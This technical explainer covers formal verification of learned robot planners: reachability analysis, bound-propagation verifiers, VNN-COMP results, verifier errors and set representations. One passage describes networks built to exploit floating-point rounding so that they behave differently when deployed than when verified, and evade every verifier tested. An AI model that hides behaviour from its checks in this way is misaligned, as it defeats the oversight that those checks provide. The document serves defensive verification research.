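# Formal verification and reachability analysis of learned robot planners

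## The planner, the model of the robot and the claim to be proved

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called its specification, in every case the specification covers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from digital circuits and safety-critical software to hand-designed robot controllers, and then to learned ones. Reachability analysis is a family of verification methods suited to moving machines. It computes where a robot could be at each moment and checks whether any of those positions are in places the robot must not enter.

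Neural networks make verification harder because an engineer cannot predict what the robot will do in front of a glass door, for example, by reading the network's weights. The weights are constants, set by training, in a long chain of arithmetic. A proof must either analyze this arithmetic or check only the network's outputs.

### Learned planners

A learned planner is a component, trained on data, that chooses what a robot does next. The smallest are networks that take a few numbers, such as position, heading and speed, and return a control input such as a steering angle. Proofs about a complete robot system usually concern planners this small and simple. For instance, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) assumes a plain layered network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

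A generative motion planner produces a motion plan, which is a sequence of control inputs or positions over time. It starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a movement like those in its training data. Diffusion Policy is a well-known example. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that it handles situations where several different movements would be reasonable, and that it improved on earlier methods by 46.9% on average. Because the starting numbers are random, two runs from the same position can give different motions, so a proof must either cover every random draw or show only that the claim holds with some probability.

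Language models write task plans, which are sequences of named actions such as "go to the kitchen, pick up the cup". PaLM-E, an early planner, had 562 billion parameters. A current one, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, plans multi-step tasks and hands the motor work to a separate vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. At each time $t$, the vision-language-action model receives images $I_t$, an instruction $\ell_t$ and readings $q_t$ from the robot's joints, and returns a chunk of the next $H$ actions. According to Kadam and Parsa, most recent models of this type have 3 to 7 billion parameters and run a few times a second, while the robot needs tens of commands a second. Returning several actions at once helps to fill this gap.

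A robot can thus have two learned planners that need different specifications. The specification for the task planner restricts the order of actions, while the one for the motion planner restricts where the robot's body goes.

### The closed loop

The state $x$ is the list of numbers that describe the robot at one moment. A dynamics model $f$ is the set of equations that give the next state from the present state, the control input $u$ and the disturbance $w$, which stands for whatever the equations cannot predict, such as a gust or a slipping wheel:

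$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t).$$

If a planner $\pi$ supplies the control input, then $u_t = \pi(x_t)$, and substitution gives the closed loop, planner and robot together:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t).$$

Each output of the planner changes the state it receives next. A small steering error moves the robot to a place where the network computes a different steering angle. Knowing the limits of the network's output is therefore not enough to know where the robot ends up. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) treat the planner and dynamics as one composite function. Their program, which computes guaranteed limits on the outputs of networks, can then also compute limits on the robot's next state.

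In this notation, the planner's input is the state, but a large vision-language-action model works from images. Modeling the closed loop would require another equation that gives the camera image for every possible state. Writing that equation for a kitchen would be far harder than writing down the physics of a wheel.

### The safety claim

Let $X_0$ be the set of possible starting states, $W$ the set of allowed disturbances, $A$ the unsafe set and $T$ the number of time steps. The basic claim is

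$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \ \forall w_0,\dots,w_{T-1} \in W,\ \ \forall t \in \{0,\dots,T\}:\quad x_t \notin A.$$

The claim is that from every allowed start, and under every allowed sequence of disturbances, the state stays outside the unsafe set up to time $T$. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lets the unsafe set differ from step to step, so it can represent a moving obstacle if the obstacle's possible positions are known. It also requires every run to reach a goal set, since otherwise a robot that never moves would pass. More complex requirements on order and time need temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter B before A is done".

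The proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The engineer supplies $f$, $X_0$, $W$, $A$ and $T$, and the proof does not check whether the floor has as much grip as $f$ implies or whether $A$ omits something, such as a cat. The choice of time step is also an assumption. A claim about states at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on does not cover what happens between them, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s with steps of 0.1 s travels 5 cm per step.

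Even the planner in the formula is an idealisation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, whereas the robot's computer rounds. In double-precision arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes to 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences to behave differently on the deployed machine than in exact arithmetic, and every verifier they tested missed it. Those networks were deliberately sabotaged, so they show what a proof can miss but give little evidence of how often an honestly trained network would go wrong.

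### Reachable sets

The claim ranges over infinitely many runs. Reachability analysis makes it manageable by moving whole sets forward instead of single states. The reachable set $R_t$ contains every state the robot can be in at time $t$, for every allowed start and disturbance:

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x), w) : x \in R_t,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

The safety claim holds exactly when no $R_t$ up to time $T$ overlaps $A$. The calculation can also run backward from the unsafe set to find all the states that could lead into it. The robot is safe if it starts outside that set of states.

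Reachable sets can rarely be computed exactly when a network is in the loop, because their shapes become too intricate. Programs instead compute an over-approximation, a set $\hat R_t$ that contains $R_t$ and may be larger. They store it as a simple shape such as a box or a zonotope (a centrally symmetric shape kept as a centre and a list of direction vectors). If $\hat R_t$ does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does $R_t$, and the claim holds.

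### A braking robot

For example, a robot might drive along a line at 0.5 m/s, react to a stop command after 0.2 s and then brake at 0.5 m/s². It would travel $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ m during the reaction time and $0.5^2 / (2 \times 0.5) = 0.25$ m while braking, so it would stop after 0.35 m.

If the robot's position at the stop command is uncertain by 0.05 m in either direction, the central run still ends at 0.35 m, but the possible stopping points range from 0.30 m to 0.40 m. An obstacle at 0.45 m is beyond this range, so the robot provably avoids it. An obstacle at 0.38 m is within the range, so the robot could hit it. Simulating only the central run would miss this danger, because that run stops 0.03 m short of the obstacle. A robot that started 0.04 m further forward would need to reach 0.39 m to stop, and would hit the obstacle first.

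The reachable set here is exact, but a cruder bound shows the effect of over-approximation. Braking takes 1 s and the speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s, so the robot travels at most 0.5 m while braking. Adding the reaction distance and the start uncertainty gives a reach of 0.65 m. This bound is valid but too loose to prove that the robot stops before the obstacle at 0.45 m. Dividing the braking time into six equal intervals and using the highest speed in each reduces the bound to about 0.44 m, which is enough for the proof. Finer intervals cannot prove safety for the obstacle at 0.38 m, because the true reach is 0.40 m.

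The example also shows that the proof depends on its assumptions. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.5, the reach grows to 0.46 m and the robot can hit the obstacle it was proved to avoid, even though the calculation is still correct. To fix this, the engineer would have to include weaker braking in the disturbance set and accept a longer reach, and could no longer prove some of the safety claims.

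### Sound and complete

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its assumptions hold. Both the crude bound of 0.65 m and the finer one are sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind as true or false. The crude bound is not complete, because it cannot settle the question for the obstacle at 0.45 m. Verification programs report this outcome, and the one that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" may mean that the robot is unsafe or only that the computed set is too large.

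A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, so in practice sound programs are compared by how often they reach a verdict before time runs out. The usual remedy for an "unknown" is to divide the problem and try again, much as we cut the braking second into parts. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues divide the sets of states and the on-off cases inside the network. This technique, called branch and bound, makes verification complete for common networks considered alone.

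No such remedy exists for robots in general. Ravi and Shyamasundar, in *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems*, start from the known result that reachability is undecidable even for a restricted class of linear hybrid systems. Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with switches between modes such as driving and braking. Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs. The safety claim only covers the time up to a finite $T$, which avoids part of this difficulty.

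### Why test runs do not establish the claim

With the obstacle back at 0.38 m, every start more than 0.03 m forward of the centre ends in a collision, and these starts make up a fifth of the range. Ten test runs from random starts would all avoid a collision about 11% of the time. If the obstacle is moved to 0.399 m, only 1% of starts end in a collision, and a hundred random runs would all avoid one 37% of the time.

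A tester can try the most forward start instead of random ones, because a robot that begins further forward always stops further forward. This reasoning is a small proof that depends on knowing the physics. Neural networks in general allow no such shortcut, because their output can change sharply between two tested inputs and the worst start may lie anywhere in the set. A failed run does disprove the claim, and searching for one, called falsification, takes little compute and finds real faults. Akinwande and colleagues write in the FABRIC paper that falsification is widely used in industry because it scales, but that a finite set of scenarios gives no formal guarantee.

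The same limit applies to benchmark scores. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. Google DeepMind (2026) released the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests, among other things, how well a planning model rejects unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when uncertain. A good score gives some reason for confidence in similar situations but doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way in a new kitchen.

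### Three kinds of guarantee

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety evidence into formal, statistical and empirical classes. Test runs and benchmarks are empirical and guarantee nothing beyond the cases tried. The formal class needs to be divided further by where the dynamics model comes from, which leaves three kinds of guarantee.

**For all cases under a model.** The braking proof is an example. The engineer writes down $f$ and $W$, and the conclusion holds for every run they allow but isn't guaranteed for runs outside the model.

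A claim can be proved for every model of the robot that is consistent with recorded data. Suppose nobody knows how hard the robot brakes, but in one recorded stop from 0.5 m/s it took 0.25 m to brake, measured to within 0.01 m. Any deceleration between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 m/s² could have produced that recording. With the weakest, the robot's reach is 0.41 m, still short of the obstacle at 0.45 m. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021) do this for systems of equations. They compute a set that contains every linear model able to explain the recorded motion, and propagate the starting states through all of those models at once. The guarantee holds only if the noise stays within the assumed limit and the robot still obeys the same equations as it did during the recording.

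Conformal prediction bounds a robot's stopping distance with a stated probability. If 99 stops are recorded under the conditions of normal use, and the next stop comes independently from the same conditions, it will be no longer than the 95th shortest of the 99 with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with $K$ recordings and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the value at position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ in the list of distances, sorted from shortest to longest. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to robots. The method needs no physical model of the robot, and the planner can be of any size. But a robot that stops a thousand times a day may exceed a 95% bound about fifty times a day, and the 95% no longer applies if the floor is wetter than it was during the recordings.

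These claims shouldn't be ranked by strength alone, because a proof that covers every case but assumes the wrong braking behavior can be less useful than a valid 95% guarantee based on the correct behavior.

### Before deployment and during operation

All three guarantees can be established either before deployment or while the robot runs. A check before deployment has to cover every situation the planner may encounter, so $X_0$ is large and $\pi$ stays in the formula with all its weights. A runtime check, which tests a proposed plan or action before the robot carries it out, is a much smaller problem. $X_0$ covers only the current state, plus or minus the measurement error. The planner has already produced its motion plan $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$, so these known numbers replace $\pi(x_t)$. The calculation is the same whether they came from a network with a hundred weights or seven billion.

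The check must, however, finish before the robot needs its next command, and it covers only one plan at a time. The system also needs a fallback for when the result is "unsafe" or "unknown". Manganaris and colleagues describe monitors that halt the robot so that a person can step in. Other systems keep a fail-safe manoeuvre ready, which is a stored motion, usually braking to a stop, already shown to be safe from the present state. A safety filter goes further and changes the proposed action. If the planner proposes driving at 0.5 m/s toward the point where the robot must begin to stop for the obstacle at 0.38 m, a filter could lower the speed to 0.48 m/s. The worst-case stopping point would then be 0.376 m, short of the obstacle, so the robot could continue.

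## Proofs about a neural network on its own

An engineer can prove, without a dynamics model, that a trained network's output stays within given limits for every input in a given range. Programs called verifiers check such properties, and proofs about a complete robot system often build on their results.

### Input-output properties

An input-output property has a precondition $P$, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition $Q$, which the outputs must satisfy. Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, write the property of a network $N$ as

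$$P(x) \rightarrow Q(N(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

For a small steering network, $P$ could be that an obstacle is 1 to 2 m ahead and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s at most. $Q$ could be that the network steers at least 10° to the left.

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies $P$ but violates $Q$. If it finds one, it returns "sat" (satisfiable) and the property is false, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. If it proves that no counterexample exists, it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and the property holds.

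A precondition such as "there is a cup in the picture" has no formula, so for networks that take images, researchers usually prove local robustness instead. This means that the network's answer for one particular image stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

### Why exact checking is hard

A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through and off when it returns zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can check the property quickly. The difficulty is that each unit whose input has an undetermined sign over the range doubles the number of patterns to check. A unit whose input stays positive or stays negative throughout the range adds none. Twenty undetermined units give about a million patterns, and 300 give about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

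A clever program can skip most of these cases for many networks, but probably not for all. Mandal and colleagues cite the proof that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and no known algorithm solves all of them in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles. One way to build such a network gives every variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, the network computes $\mathrm{relu}(c - a - b)$, which is 1 if the values break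 the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only when the values satisfy every clause. The second output sums $\mathrm{relu}(x_i) - \mathrm{relu}(2x_i - 1)$ over all variables and is zero only if each $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would thus solve every such puzzle fast.

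### Exact encodings

The earliest verifiers used a general satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver to solve the whole problem. An SMT solver combines a search through logical alternatives with a solver for arithmetic. It treats each unit $y = \mathrm{relu}(z)$ as a choice between two cases, either $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$, or $z \ge 0$ and $y = z$.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1. If $z$ lies between known limits $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraints are

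$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,d, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-d).$$

Setting $d = 1$ forces $y = z$, and $d = 0$ forces $y = 0$. The solver first lets $d$ take fractional values, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve. If that does not settle the question, the solver fixes the $d$ variables one at a time. When the limits $l$ and $u$ are loose, the fractional version rules out very little, so even an exact method needs tight bounds on every unit.

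Li and colleagues write that both approaches typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, and that mixed-integer encodings suit only relatively shallow networks. The verifier they describe, α,β-CROWN, still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after computing tight limits with the methods below.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It passes limits on the inputs through the network layer by layer to get limits on the outputs. If every output within those limits satisfies $Q$, the property holds.

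The simplest limits are intervals. Take the network

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The network computes the absolute value of $x$, so its true range is $[0, 1]$. Interval arithmetic bounds each of the two units by $[0, 1]$ and adds the intervals to get $[0, 2]$. This result is sound but twice as wide as the true range, because interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same $x$ and can never both be 1. A verifier using these intervals could not prove that $y$ stays below 1.5.

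Linear bound propagation keeps that record. The CROWN method, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, encloses each unit of undetermined sign between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid. In the example $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both units, so

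$$\mathrm{relu}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{relu}(-x) \le \frac{-x+1}{2}.$$

The $x$ terms cancel in the sum, which leaves $y \le 1$. When both units use the same slope $\alpha$, the lower lines $\alpha x$ and $-\alpha x$ also cancel, which leaves $y \ge 0$. This gives the exact range $[0, 1]$ without splitting into cases.

In a deep network, CROWN works backward from the output, layer by layer. It replaces each unit with its lower or upper bounding line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function $a^\top x + b$ that the network's output can never fall below. Its minimum over a box of inputs is easy to compute because each input takes its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest value if its coefficient is negative.

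### Optimised slopes

The choice of $\alpha$ can decide whether a proof succeeds. The term that tests for 0 or 1 in the logic puzzle is a good example:

$$t = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(2x-1), \qquad x \in [0, 1].$$

The function $t$ rises to ½ at $x = ½$ and falls back to zero at $x = 1$. The first unit is always on and equals $x$. The second is at least $\alpha(2x-1)$, its lower line, so $t \le x - \alpha(2x-1)$. This bound is $x$ when $\alpha = 0$ and $1 - x$ when $\alpha = 1$, so either choice proves only that $t \le 1$. When $\alpha = ½$, the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is exactly ½.

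α-CROWN treats the slopes of all units as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. Because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the program can stop at any time. Stopping early makes the bound looser but never wrong.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier divides the problem. Splitting the absolute-value example at $x = 0$ makes interval arithmetic exact. On $[-1, 0]$, the first unit is off and the second lies in $[0, 1]$, and on $[0, 1]$ the reverse holds. The output bound is $[0, 1]$ on each half, so it is also $[0, 1]$ on the full input range $[-1, 1]$.

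Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes bounds for a piece of the problem, discards the piece if the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise splits it again. It stops when no pieces are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few. Halving the range of each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would give $2^{3072}$, so for image networks a verifier splits on units instead, with one branch for the case where a unit is on and another for the case where it is off. A bound computed over the whole input box doesn't take into account which case applies, so α,β-CROWN adds a term that does, with an adjustable weight β, to tighten the bound.

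Once a branch fixes every undetermined unit, the network is linear on that branch, and a linear program can check that branch exactly. The search therefore always ends, so the method is complete for ReLU networks, though it may have to go through all the cases first.

### The aircraft-avoidance networks

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT-style method that extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming to ReLU units. It lets a unit temporarily violate $y = \mathrm{relu}(z)$, tries to repair the violation, and splits the problem into two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

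Katz et al. (2017) tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks made for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked is that the networks never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

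Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, for a total of 186 checks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original times ranged from seconds to days and that some checks never finished. In the 2025 competition, each check had a limit of 116 seconds, and three verifiers settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Part of the speed-up comes from newer hardware rather than better algorithms. A counterexample is an input for which a network's scores break a stated rule, and it does not necessarily mean a collision.

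### The verification competition

Researchers compare verification programs in a yearly contest, VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The organisers run every program on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. Each benchmark, a group of related instances, counts equally in the total.

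α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2025 with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox followed. The winner settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. But 1,080 of these concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and the average hides large differences between benchmarks, as these results from Kaulen and colleagues show.

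| Benchmark, 2025 | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

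The largest network also has a perfect score. Its properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all of them, and if the changes are small enough, most units keep a fixed sign. The difficulty of verification depends more on the number of units without a fixed sign, and how they interact, than on the number of parameters. A claim to have verified a network with 138 million parameters is therefore weak unless it includes the size of the input range.

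Those ranges can be very small. MetaRoom is the benchmark that comes closest to testing a mobile robot's camera. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object while the camera moves by amounts such as 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025°. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances, but a driving robot's camera shakes by far more than 0.01 mm.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results that the organisers presented in Lisbon in July 2026. The contest grew to 13 programs and its main track to 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of those instances (94%). On CIFAR-100 networks it settled 160 of 200, up from 129, although the comparison is rough because the images may differ from year to year.

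Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. It combines most of the methods above and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

Another new entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then runs bound propagation with optimised slopes, but never branches. It settled 1,551 instances, about half as many as the winner.

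Some properties are hard to verify even for networks whose training was meant to make verification easy. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and 2,994 timed out. He chose 60 of these properties for the 2026 contest, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out and another 18 for which it had needed more than 100 seconds. In the contest, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

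The contest is biased because the teams propose many of the benchmarks, vote on which ones enter the main track, and may tune their programs to each benchmark. An engineer with a new network and no tuning should expect a lower success rate.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can have bugs, and a false "holds" is far more dangerous than an "unknown". The contest detects a false proof only if another program produces a valid counterexample, so the actual number of errors may be higher than the contest reports.

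Some errors occur because a tool reports that a property holds when its method cannot prove it. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. In 2025 it reported "holds" for 795 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier properties. α,β-CROWN proved 433 and found counterexamples to the other 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were false. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

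NNV reported 190 of 200 properties of the CIFAR-100 networks as proved, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must have been wrong. The cause may be NNV's conformal-prediction method for larger networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Complete methods can fail too. SoundnessBench is a set of networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. All 50 of its 2025 properties were false, yet CORA reported 18 as proved and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team also built the benchmark, so this result is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

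In 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer traced its poor results partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. Such a bug wastes time but doesn't cause an unsafe network to be reported as safe.

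### Rounding and the deployed network

Rounding affects even a verifier without bugs. The verifier rounds while it computes bounds, so a computed upper limit can be slightly below the true one. The robot's computer also rounds, and the sabotaged networks of Szász and colleagues exploited this second kind of rounding.

The effect appeared in the contest without any sabotage. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another. They scored the results twice, once requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly and once accepting those that missed by up to one millionth. Under the tolerant rule, CORA's count of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17. Their false proofs on SoundnessBench had earned points under the exact rule.

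Allowing a tolerance can also make a true property appear false. In the absolute-value network, $y$ stays below 1 for every $x$ between −0.99995 and 0.99995. If the judge lets the input exceed its limits by 0.0001, $x = 1$ counts as a counterexample. In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to meet its limits exactly, and they recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001 still earned its points, but did not count against a program that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference computation also rounds, so the answer in borderline cases still depends on the machine.

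An engineer has several ways to reduce these risks:

- **Rounding outward.** A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its own rounding never makes a bound too tight. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not extend this to its faster graphics-processor mode.
- **Leaving a margin.** If the deployed network's output can differ from the exact value by at most 0.001, proving that a clearance is at least 0.001 ensures that it never drops below zero in operation. The engineer has to justify that error limit for the actual hardware and software.
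- **Checking the proof separately.** Some verifiers can write out a proof that a smaller, simpler program checks. The contest organisers want to require this eventually. It protects against bugs in the verifier, but doesn't by itself close the gap to the deployed machine.

The gap can also be much larger than a rounding error, because researchers often simplify a network before they verify it. The contest's YOLO benchmark, for example, replaces the main part of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network. A proof about the simplified version does not apply to the original. Mandal and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained a controller for docking spacecraft. They reduced its two hidden layers from 256 units to 20 and used ReLU units from the start, so that they could verify the network they trained. However, this approach limits the planner to networks that can be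 verified.

### How far transformers can be verified

Language models and vision-language-action models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention step multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, then applies the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division. A verifier can make a ReLU unit exactly linear by splitting it once, but a product of two varying numbers stays curved after any number of splits, so its bounds get tighter without becoming exact.

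The vision transformers in the 2025 contest had two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The networks classified small images with about 60% accuracy. For changes of 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties (62.5%) within 100 seconds each, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. The designers had removed the easy cases and those with known counterexamples, so 62.5% isn't the share of all images on which a proof would succeed. A vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters is about 40,000 times as large as these networks.

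Verifiers can do more when few inputs vary. One benchmark contains image generators, some of them transformers, that produce a picture of a car at a requested distance. Only five input numbers vary, within small ranges, and α,β-CROWN settled all 21 of the benchmark's instances in 2025.

In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a transformer language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate two-layer network uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Only the two-layer network is verified. The researchers drew a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and proved that this network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not guarantee that another rewording's numbers will fall inside the box. The same problem would arise for a robot's language-model planner if only a small network that processes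 its output were verified.

### One decision at a time

An input-output property concerns a single pass through the network, so proving it for every input does not establish the safety claim, which covers every state along the robot's path.

Even if a verifier proves that a collision-avoidance network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, the network could alternate between left and right from one moment to the next. Each advisory would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would keep flying almost straight toward the intruder. Ruling this out requires a proof about the closed loop of network and aircraft.

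## Proofs about the network and the robot's motion together

A closed-loop proof has to cover both the network's decisions and the resulting motion. The usual method, forward reachability, begins with the set of possible starting states and repeats two steps. It first bounds the network's output over the current set, using the same bound propagation as for a network on its own. It then applies the dynamics model to the states and possible control inputs to compute a set that contains every possible next state. The next round starts from that set.

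The whole proof is sound if every round is sound. But each round starts from the previous round's over-approximation, so small errors can build up until the computed set is too large to be useful.

### How the error grows

Suppose a robot follows a line painted on the floor. It is $x$ metres to one side of the line, and its controller removes half of that distance at each step:

$$x' = x - u, \qquad u = 0.5x.$$

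Substitution gives $x' = 0.5x$, so a robot that starts within 1 m of the line is within 1 mm of it after ten steps.

A program that stores $x$ and $u$ as two independent intervals gets a very different answer. It starts with $x$ between −1 and 1 and correctly computes that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. When it subtracts the intervals, it includes the case where $x = 1$ and $u = -0.5$, which gives 1.5. This combination never occurs, because the controller returns 0.5 when $x = 1$. The computed set grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step and is about 58 times its original size after ten steps.

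The error arises because the program discards the dependence of $u$ on $x$. The limits on $u$ were exact, so a better network verifier would not have helped.

Splitting the starting set helps, but each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. The program needs 58 pieces to keep each one within the width of the original set after ten steps. If the robot has four state variables that all behave this way, the program needs about 11 million pieces, and with twelve it needs about $10^{21}$.

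Keeping the dependence of $u$ on $x$ takes far less computation. If the program stores $u$ as the expression $0.5x$, the subtraction gives $0.5x$ and the set halves as it should. Bounds on a real network also contain some error, for example $u = 0.5x + e$ with $e$ between −0.05 and 0.05. The largest possible distance from the line is then half the previous one plus 0.05 m. This distance shrinks toward 0.1 m, so the error from the network's bounds no longer builds up.

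### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

The shape a program uses to store its sets determines how much of this dependence it keeps. A box has separate limits for each state variable and doesn't record how the variables are related, which makes boxes especially poor for robots that turn. If a square turns by 45° and the program encloses it in an upright box, the box's sides are 1.41 times as long as the square's. If the program keeps turning the box by 45° and enclosing the result in a new box each time, then after eight turns the original square would be back where it started, but the box's sides are 16 times as long as the square's. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

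A zonotope stores a centre $c$ and a list of direction vectors $g_i$, each multiplied by its own factor $\beta_i$ between −1 and 1:

$$x = c + \beta_1 g_1 + \beta_2 g_2 + \dots + \beta_m g_m.$$

In the line-following example, $x = \beta_1$ and $u = 0.5\beta_1$. Both use the same factor, so $x - u = 0.5\beta_1$. Rotating a zonotope only rotates its vectors, which avoids the wrapping effect. But every nonlinear operation adds vectors to cover its error, and programs occasionally merge some of them to keep the list short, which discards some of the dependence between variables.

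Zonotopes record only linear relations. If $u = x^2$ and $x = \beta_1$, even the tightest zonotope lets $u$ take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of $x$. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can store $u = \beta_1^2$ exactly and represent curved sets. However, testing whether a curved set overlaps an obstacle is harder.

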